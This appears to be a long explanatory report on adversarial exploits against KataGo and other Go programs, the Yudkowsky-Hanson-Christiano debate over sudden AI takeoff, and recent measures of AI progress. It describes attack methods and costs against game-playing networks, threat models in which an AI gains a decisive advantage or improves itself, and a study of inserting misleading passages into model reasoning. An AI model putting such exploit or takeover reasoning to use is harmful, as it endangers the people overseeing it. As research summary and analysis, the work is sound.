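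ResTNet played an adversary that had learned its strategy against KataGo, not one trained to beat ResTNet. The result therefore shows resistance to an old attack, which KataGo's developers had also achieved. ResTNet evaluated rings more accurately than the convolutional network did, but still poorly. With each point scored as 1 if it belongs to Black and −1 if it belongs to White, ResTNet's average squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. A network that always output 0, meaning undecided, would have an error of at most 1.

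Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a transformer, so they suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against itself does little to make a program explore. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million human games, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings badly, so self-play is probably not the whole explanation. Rings are rare in human games too, and a network trained on few of them may misjudge them wherever its games come from.

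### Known attacks and new attacks

For each new attack, the table gives the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversaries it was built from, as a share of the computation used to train its victim.

| Program | Wins by a known attack | Wins by a new attack | Cost of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | none known | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
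| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | a few percent | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |
| ResTNet | 24%, starting with a ring | no test | unknown |

(The 10 percent in the first row differs from the original study's figure of just under 14 percent because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.)

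The second column covers only opponents that already existed, so it is a poor guide to exploitability. Training against a list of attacks reduces losses to opponents on the list, but it reduces losses to others only if the program learns something general. KataGo seems to learn ring shapes more or less one by one, whereas a person who understands why a ring can die applies the idea to any shape. A defence therefore needs to be tested against an attacker that trains against the defended program, and ResTNet is the only defence in the table that has not been tested this way.

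The two kinds of adversarial training also left some of the same weaknesses. The ninth adversary from the repeated rounds had never trained against the December 2023 version of KataGo, but won 36 percent of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

The defences did make attacks somewhat harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where most of the team worked, points out that the new attacks needed more computation than the attack on undefended KataGo. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. But the computation used to train KataGo had grown even faster, so the attack took slightly less computation relative to KataGo's training. The successful attacks also became more uniform. The adversary that beat the December 2023 version built nearly the same shape inside its ring in every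 game, perhaps because other shapes no longer worked.

None of the programs Tseng and colleagues defended is human-robust. An amateur can stop all the ring attacks they illustrate by capturing the small group inside before the ring dies, and can stop the gift attack by not offering the gift. The programs also have poor inference-compute robustness against the strongest adversaries, because each needs more search to beat them than to beat a copy of itself.

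### What might work better

Tseng and colleagues still think adversarial training could succeed if a program faced enough different attacks, because defending against each known attack takes little compute. In their nine rounds, the defence took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Finding attacks with less compute would allow many more rounds. One idea is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker disturbs the numbers inside the network directly instead of searching for moves that lead to a harmful position.

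Another way to find weaknesses with little compute is to search for positions without training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a given program does badly. It requires no network training and no knowledge of how the program works inside. This might suit KataGo, whose developers can start self-play from any position they like. It is an open question whether such a search would find rings in a space as large as Go.

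More varied opponents could also help. A method called PSRO builds up a population of strategies, training each new one to do well against a mixture of those already in it. MAESTRO, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* also describes, chooses opponents and environments together. Like AlphaStar's league, these methods are meant to find weaknesses as part of normal training. But the new opponents would have to be very different from the program itself, and finding them would still take a lot of training, even with a larger population. The original adversary needed a great deal of training before it found a ring attack that worked against deep search.

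In Tseng and colleagues' preliminary experiments, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when 20 percent or more of its training data came from games against the adversary. With 5 percent or less, it learned the defence more slowly. The team settled on about 10 percent, which corresponds to 18 percent of the games because KataGo learns only from its own moves in games against the adversary. The final program still lost some strength, possibly in part because the team had also switched off several of KataGo's usual training techniques.

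A program could also keep learning while people attack it. The adversaries in all these experiments trained against frozen copies, and a program that changed after each defeat would be a harder target. KataGo's developers have taken a very small step in this direction. According to the release notes for version 1.16.4 (October 2025), an experimental feature stores corrections during analysis. If a user plays through a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, KataGo is then much more likely to find that move from earlier positions too. The feature is off by default and works only if someone leads the program to its mistake.

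### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, the May 2024 network seems to be the latest version of KataGo against which anyone has trained a new adversary and published the results. A larger type of KataGo network was already available that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because doing so would have required more work on their software.

KataGo's developers have continued to fix individual weaknesses. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a network finished in late 2024 may lack some corrections for blind spots because the training to correct them was continuing through 2025.

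The bigger change is KataGo's move to transformers. Its update log records the first official release to support them on 29 July 2026, and the first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August. By mid-November, the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer. It may evaluate rings better than its predecessors, as ResTNet did, or it may have kept the weakness, as Tseng and colleagues' transformer did. Its rating can't show which, because it comes only from games against other KataGo networks.

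## Do these results make a sudden takeoff of general AI more likely?

AlphaGo Zero makes a sudden takeoff somewhat more plausible, mainly by removing one reason for ruling it out. It shows that very fast gains do not always require self-modification. Takeoff here means general AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is harder to say whether AlphaGo Zero tells us much about general AI. Three people have shaped the dispute: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's comment on AlphaGo Zero; the economist Robin Hanson; and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

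### Yudkowsky's argument from Go

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already debated takeoff in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did, while Yudkowsky expected a rise lasting between a few hours and a few years. Hanson put little weight on an AI's architecture (its basic design) and thought progress would depend on knowledge built up field by field and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world, an event both men call "foom".

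In the comment published by MIRI in October 2017, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. His argument has four premises about Go and an unstated fifth about everything else:

1. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it.
2. Its architecture was simpler than its predecessor's, with one network and no hand-made features.
3. In about two years, Go programs went from being unable to challenge professionals to being far better than any human.
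4. No program redesigned itself along the way.
5. What happened in Go can also happen across the many tasks that a general AI would have to master.

If all five are true, general AI could rise very fast even without self-improvement.

The premises about Go are largely right, although DeepMind used human games to develop the method before training without them. The fifth premise is the weak one. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but he argued that AlphaGo also lacks whatever makes humans so versatile. If even an AI with that versatility had to progress slowly and in one field at a time, he reasoned, a program without it should not have advanced as AlphaGo Zero did.

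He had lost money betting against such fast progress and did not claim to have foreseen the result. He took this as a sign that his position in the 2008 debate had been too moderate.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could outgrow the rest of the world combined across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He argued that rapid progress at a single game has little bearing on whether one system could do this, because AI has often progressed rapidly on narrow problems while average progress across all fields has been slow.

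Hanson grouped AlphaGo Zero with other simple, general tools. Computers have long sorted lists better than any human, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions using little more than matrix arithmetic. Such tools work in many fields, yet all of them together had not come close to human breadth, and Hanson saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed to reach it.

Hanson also clarified that architecture can matter a great deal in a small program with one job. But he said most software solves problems by combining many simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He expected the same to be true of any AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He thought the best evidence would come from how complex such systems are, and the human brain is arguably the only example so far. He conceded that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

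A commenter who leaned towards Hanson named two findings that would shift opinion towards Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero would fit such a record, but it is only one example.

In an earlier exchange about Go, Hanson explained why he expected broad progress to be steady. Innovation is "lumpy", meaning that some advances bring far more gain for the effort than others. A small team working in secret can sometimes transform one product, but a nation's economy grows much more evenly because it combines the work of many teams and most of the value comes from small advances. Hanson expected many firms to build general AI together, with none far ahead, because it would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a product's.

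A little statistics shows what this argument depends on. Suppose the yearly gain on each of n tasks has standard deviation σ, and the gains on any two tasks have correlation ρ. The average gain then has standard deviation

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The average across 10,000 unrelated tasks (ρ = 0) varies only 1 percent as much as a single task. With a correlation of 0.25, it varies at least half as much, however many tasks there are. Broad progress is therefore steady only if most innovations help with just a few tasks. AlphaZero is some evidence that an innovation can help with more tasks than that, because nearly the same procedure worked in chess, shogi and Go. But these games are similar, and StarCraft and Stratego needed quite different methods.

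Hanson asked anyone who thought AI was an exception to collect data on many software projects and show that AI innovations are broader and lumpier than others. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later questioned this kind of reasoning in an exchange with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said that whether a reachable algorithm could do science at a human level without enormous computation is a fact about the physical world, and he did not see why the usual size of innovations was relevant to it. He is right that statistics cannot settle the question, but while nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, the record of past innovations is one of the few guides to how likely it is.

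### Christiano's explanation of the jump in Go

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for gradual change in a different way. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, he argued, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that AI will already transform the world. He turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output now grows just under 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take 19 percent a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

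Go looks like an awkward case for Christiano, and he addressed it in a discussion with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021, which MIRI (2021) published that November. He said it is easier to improve things people have spent little money on. A single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, a Go program that preceded AlphaGo, and DeepMind then put a large team on the problem. Christiano expected that kind of change to produce a jump worth a few years of ordinary progress. He did not expect the same for general AI, because by the time it was developed an entire industry would have invested trillions of dollars and found most of the easy gains.

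A week later, in a conversation between Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he estimated how far ahead of schedule DeepMind had been. He first said about five years, then recalculated using Elo ratings. DeepMind's best program was rated about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. At that rate, DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in about five, a lead of 11 years. He subtracted some years for faster hardware during play and for the way self-play inflates ratings, but his final best guess was still about 10 years. His explanation therefore has to account for a lead of about a decade.

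Yudkowsky answered that people can always find some measure by which the past looks smooth. He did not recall anyone in AI saying, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat the professionals. Christiano replied that the graph of Go progress he used dated from 2014, so nobody had chosen it with hindsight. But the graph did not lead people to predict what happened next, so Yudkowsky's point about forecasting still holds.

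He also objected to the argument from investment. Companies were spending billions on better software before AlphaGo, yet no other corporate-backed team of about 15 people was trying to build a similar system. Similarly, the world might spend a trillion dollars on AI while hardly anyone works on the approach that leads to general AI. He noted that the Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of all spending on developing ways to travel.

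Chess is a useful comparison because developers had worked much harder on it than on Go. AlphaZero used nearly the same method in both games, but it beat Stockfish by only about 52 Elo points in their 1,000-game chess match. The comparison is imperfect, partly because many games were drawn and partly because chess programs may have had less room to improve. Even so, Christiano's account predicts this pattern of a jump in Go, which had been neglected, and a modest gain in chess. Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion about what the chess trend should look like.

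The explanation would be more convincing if Christiano could say in advance how much progress a given amount of effort should produce. He acknowledged that predicting AlphaGo Zero would require knowing how progress depends on research spending. In a November 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games, as a result that would refute Christiano's view if it held up, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into that problem. This is a better kind of test than Go because Christiano couldn't explain the result by saying that nobody had tried.

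### Fast gains before self-improvement

Yudkowsky went further in a chat in early September 2021, which MIRI (2021) published on 11 November. An anonymous participant doubted that systems like the language model GPT could easily lead to rapid self-improvement, and asked how likely a "hard takeoff" was. Yudkowsky replied that very simple architectures had turned out to generalise and to improve surprisingly fast when given more computation. "You could have fast capability gain well before anything like a FOOM started," he wrote. He thought AI might therefore stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

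The remark is about general-purpose systems that improve with scale, so it does not rest on Go alone. In the same chat, Yudkowsky said that an AI significantly beyond humans in every respect would tend to improve itself explosively, so he had not adopted gradualism. He now treated a fast rise through the human range and a runaway process above it as separate events that might or might not happen together. AlphaGo Zero is evidence only that the first event is possible.

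That makes it relevant even to people who doubt that AI systems will redesign themselves. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that self-improvement is substantially less likely than most accounts assume, but adds that humans could build dangerous superintelligence without AI's help. People may also choose to automate AI research regardless of what an AI would want. In a statement reproduced by Clark, senior figures at several leading AI companies say these companies believe they could be close to doing so.

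### From a closed game to the open world

AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, quickly and cheaply, and the rules always determine a winner. Most real-world work lacks some of these advantages. If each trial were a laboratory experiment lasting an hour, 4.9 million of them would take about 560 years one after another, or nearly seven months in 1,000 laboratories at once. If each trial took a day, the 1,000 laboratories would need more than 13 years.

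Yudkowsky wrote that opponents of fast takeoff might now object that the world contains many facts that even a very fast learner cannot pick up quickly. He regarded this as a new assumption that people should state openly and look for evidence against, because a great deal would depend on it. He also noted that humans took centuries to learn Go, although Go is a closed system for them too.

A general AI that needs slow experiments might still improve quickly. It could read what people have already discovered, and it might learn more from each experiment than AlphaGo Zero learned from each game. Work in programming and mathematics can also be checked quickly and automatically, which makes those fields more like Go than medicine or politics are. But success there would not show that AI could improve as quickly elsewhere. In the September dialogues, Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised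 if AI became economically important within ten years without becoming general, by advancing far in fields that allow self-play or have huge datasets.

### From training hours to calendar time

Yudkowsky's argument relies mainly on the two years that the AlphaGo project took. That period is a better guide to takeoff than the 36 hours of training because it includes much of the work of finding the method. But human researchers did that work, so the two years show how fast a strong team can improve AI, rather than how fast an AI can improve itself.

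The size of the training run also matters. Suppose general AI, like the programs trained on Hex and Connect Four, gained about the same strength from every tenfold increase in training compute, on fixed hardware and with no better methods:

| Time to reach human level | Further time for tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| 36 hours | 13.5 days |
| 6 months | 4.5 years |

The gain in strength is the same in both rows. Developers who reach human level with a small training run can go far beyond it within weeks, but if getting there takes nearly all the chips they can get, the next gain takes years unless they find more chips or better methods. How quickly AlphaGo Zero moved past human level therefore depended partly on how much of DeepMind's available compute it needed to reach that level.

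Self-improvement could change this curve, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether there is a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny, continuous change can have enormous effects because each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 more, the number falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it rises by about the same factor.

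Christiano suggested asking how long each AI system would need to foom, and guessed that this time halves each year. If so, a system that needs two years would appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would finish fooming long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier.

Smooth self-play learning curves cannot settle whether a sudden takeoff is more likely, because they come from programs with a fixed learning rule, and the disputed threshold concerns what happens when a system improves the process that improves it. Christiano did agree that AI research by AI would go extremely fast if it were like AlphaZero.

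### From one laboratory's lead to a decisive one

Yudkowsky also took DeepMind's lead as evidence against Hanson, who had expected no laboratory to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky attributed the lead to Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. The lead was real but short, since ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo all followed within about two years.

DeepMind had published its method, but a laboratory that kept a breakthrough secret might stay ahead longer. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky expected a rival to build general AI between three months and two years after the first developer. He wanted DeepMind to do more unpublished research, partly because he thought each publication shortened that gap.

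How much such a lead matters depends on how quickly the leader's AI improves. A three-month lead could be decisive if the AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, but a two-year lead might not be enough if that took five years. We can learn little about this from Go, because a superhuman Go program can't earn its developer much money or help design better chips. A general AI could do both, which might increase its developer's lead. But the developer's rivals would have much stronger reasons to catch up than anyone had in Go, and some would probably already have a system nearly as good.

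### What the rival views predict

The three views lead to different expectations about the period before a takeoff.

| Observation | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy | may show little effect until the end | doubles in four years before it doubles in one | can grow faster, through the work of many firms |
| Big jumps in heavily funded fields | can happen | rare | rare in broad systems |
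| Design of general AI | a core that generalises widely | many small, fairly predictable improvements | many tools and much detail |
| Best system's lead over its rivals | possibly decisive | usually small | small compared with the rest of the world |

The economic forecast is the clearest, but it may come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky thinks regulation could keep capable AI from raising output much before a takeoff, so slow economic growth would not reassure him. He said that if AI clearly raised growth to 10 percent a year, that would look more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

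Yudkowsky also predicted that programs would take less and less time to go from barely competent at a narrow task to better than any human. Christiano expected this to take years rather than decades on many tasks, so a faster transition alone would not be evidence for one view over the other.

A sudden advance in one field is weak evidence for a sudden takeoff of general AI, because people notice the fields that jump. If 20 fields each had an independent 5 percent chance of a sudden advance, the probability of at least one would be 64 percent. Yudkowsky said he could not have named Go in 2015 as the trend that would break and would have had to bet on a whole set of trends. A fair test would require choosing the fields beforehand, recording the investment in each, and then counting the jumps.

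### What the later exploits change

Yudkowsky based his argument on the speed of AlphaGo Zero's rise, which the exploits found in KataGo do not change. However, his claim about discarded human knowledge needs a qualification, because KataGo's developers had to add ring positions by hand to teach it something that fairly new human players can see.

The exploits matter more for the step from superhuman ability to a decisive advantage. In a struggle for control, people would look for an AI's weaknesses, and a system that is excellent on average could still lose to an opponent who found one. But the adversary that beat KataGo needed about a million practice games. People facing a dangerous AI might get no practice, and losing once could be enough to give the AI a decisive advantage.

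In September 2021, the year before the KataGo attack became public, Yudkowsky wondered whether Elo still measures the same thing far above human level, when only a few leading programs play each other, and Christiano called it "extremely problematic in that regime". Christiano's estimate that DeepMind was 10 years ahead relies on such ratings. The attack is another reason to treat that estimate as a measure of strength in ordinary games. It also lends some support to Hanson's view that broad competence requires a lot of detail, which a simple method can miss even in Go.

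## What can they tell a forecaster about today's AI systems?

The self-play programs are a better guide to which fields could see a fast rise than to when one will happen. AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in hours partly because Go met four conditions:

- A computer could simulate the game exactly and cheaply.
- The rules gave every finished game an automatic verdict.
- Google had far more computing power than anyone had yet spent on Go.
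- The human range was narrow compared with what was attainable.

The last condition matters because learning curves flatten near perfect play. AlphaGo Zero had plenty of room to improve after it passed Lee Sedol, and it ended about 1,700 Elo points above his estimated level. In noughts and crosses, any careful adult can play perfectly, so no program can do better.

| Condition | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended work |
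|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, cheap simulator | software can check each step of a formal proof | yes for small programs, less so for large systems | no |
| Automatic verdict | yes for formal proofs | partly, through tests | rarely |
| Compute not yet spent | plenty until 2026 | less, after years of heavy training | hard to say, since compute is hard to turn into practice |
| Room above the human range | yes | probably | unknown |

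Mathematics comes closest to Go. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes AI-generated results on 372 open problems, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and succeeded on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each success cost only about $1,000 to $11,000, counting the failures. Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for years, but until recently no model was good enough for computing power to help much.

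Even in mathematics, checking results is only partly automatic. Lean, a program that checks proofs, had fully verified 42 percent of the results, and the others needed human readers. People also have to decide whether a formal statement captures the original question and which questions are worth asking.

Developers can often test a program in seconds, but tests seldom cover everything its users want. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

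Open-ended work meets the fewest conditions. A manager may wait years to learn whether a research direction was good, and cannot replay those years to try another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

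### Self-play with language models

Several research groups have tried to train language models with a loop like AlphaGo Zero's. They start with a model already trained on human text, so it doesn't begin with random moves.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a single model invent programming puzzles and solve them:

1. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output.
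2. As solver, the same model sees part of this record and has to supply the rest, which may be the output, a suitable input or the program itself.
3. The interpreter checks the answer, and training rewards the solver for being right.

The proposer's reward for a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, except that a puzzle the solver never solves earns 0. A puzzle it solves one time in eight thus earns 0.875, while one it always solves earns 0. The proposer therefore learns to write puzzles at the edge of the solver's ability, which serves the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in Go.

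This training raised average scores on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

*SPIRAL* (2025), by Liu, Guertler and colleagues, studied models trained by self-play in games. A small model that played only Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against itself improved by 8.6 percent on mathematics tests and 8.4 percent on general reasoning, although it had practised neither. A stronger model already trained to reason gained only about 2 percent from the same method.

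Self-play runs into trouble sooner without an outside check on the results, such as the rules of Go, which determined who won AlphaGo Zero's games. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues had one copy of a model write mathematics questions and treated another copy's most common answer as correct. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 percent, so the model was increasingly trained on its own wrong answers.

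None of these gains resembles a rise from beginner to superhuman. The small gain in the stronger SPIRAL model suggests that self-play partly brings out abilities the model already had from earlier training. The goal also differs from that in Go, where winning is the skill researchers want. Training a language model on puzzles is useful only if solving them helps with other work.

### How fast are today's systems improving?

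METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

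The earlier figures in the table come from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| long-run trend to 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10-fold |

METR changed its tasks over time, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Growth has sped up, but without a great leap, at least until August 2025. Greenblatt thought a large increase in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, might produce very fast progress that year. Companies did increase it, but no very large jump followed. As with Jones's Hex ratings, a fairly smooth line on a logarithmic chart can still mean very rapid change in calendar time.

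The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

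Increasing the time horizon by the same factor doesn't represent the same gain in ability each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons are also much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 18 months. But Naam reports that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one, so the lag may be getting longer.

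The most abrupt change is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. That rate is 16 times the previous record of four in a year. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results.

A problem is either solved or open, so a model slightly too weak for a large group of problems adds none of them to this count, while a somewhat stronger successor may add many. Go programs likewise went from losing to champions to beating them within a narrow range of ratings. The count also depends on how many problems a company gives its model and when it publishes the results.

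### What the fall in pretraining loss adds

A language model first learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between) fell by 2 percent a year before the break and 14 percent a year after it.

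A seven-fold acceleration could have a more ordinary explanation than AI speeding up AI research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it already had. On this account, unused compute helped OpenAI's models improve quickly, as it had helped AlphaGo Zero. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

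The loss also misses much of what makes models useful. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) presented it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

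Two broader capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone explains this mismatch, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence about how fast abilities are growing.

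### Why this is not a clean repeat of AlphaGo Zero

People designed AlphaGo Zero's learning rule, and it stayed fixed during training. Today's models, by contrast, help write the code and run the experiments that produce their successors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on unusual access to the company's internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research. If "most" means more than half of the extra speed, the pace would have risen by less than 50 percent without AI's help.

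Outsiders cannot check this breakdown, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public data points can also be interpreted in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that they fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Forecasters need to distinguish the jump from the faster progress, because a jump adds to ability only once, while faster progress keeps adding to it.

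Either way, these gains are not evidence for fast progress without a self-improvement loop. They are not proof of a runaway loop either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps:

1. More capable models do more research work.
2. More research work raises total research effort, unless a shortage of compute for experiments holds it back.
3. More research effort produces more capable models.

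Progress accelerates by itself only if all three steps together are strong enough with compute held fixed. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first step. They also suggest that compute doesn't yet severely limit the second step, since research sped up when only labour had grown faster. But compute could still become a bottleneck later. He thinks the case for the third step is only a little stronger than before, and that the question could still go either way.

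AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the most important ideas, so faster progress does not mean that models are inventing the new methods. Better networks and training accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee, which suggests how much such ideas can matter. If models also learn to invent methods of that quality, forecasts based on the past rate of AI-assisted progress may be too low.

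### Some forecasts were too low

METR's findings at Anthropic surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's range starts at 1.3 times. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the AI companies had been warning that progress was very fast.

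A forecast can be difficult to score when the tasks used to measure progress change. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her median, but it used harder tasks, so her forecast may have been about right for the new tasks and far too low for the old ones.

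Go experts had made a similar mistake. Plaat recalls that before 2013 most researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and many students wrote theses confirming this. Their experiments were sound for the hardware of the time, but were little help in predicting what neural networks could do with much more compute.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues described abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small language models lacked and larger ones had. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

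Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰, which goes from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. A test that accepts only perfect answers shows almost no progress and then a sudden rise, even though p improved steadily.

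Scoring does not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the score gave credit for partial progress. The later comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows that loss alone cannot predict abilities either, because further training can add abilities without changing the loss. A model's loss can therefore follow a smooth curve while its abilities still surprise people. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's data that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

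### When strong reasoners trust a bad argument

Language models that reason well on average can also fail in ways that few people would. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) discuss models that solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning. If someone inserts a short misleading passage into an otherwise correct solution, a strong model may follow the error to a wrong answer, even if it answered the same question correctly before. Larger models are sometimes more vulnerable than smaller ones.

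The cause resembles that of KataGo's trouble with rings. Ordinary training rewards a correct final answer to a clean question, so the model gets little practice at checking the text it is given. Li and colleagues supply that practice through self-play. They take a question that the model reliably solves, keep the first part of a correct solution, and have the same model replace the next tenth or so with a plausible error. The model then continues the solution. It earns a reward as solver if it recovers, and as "polluter" if it does not.

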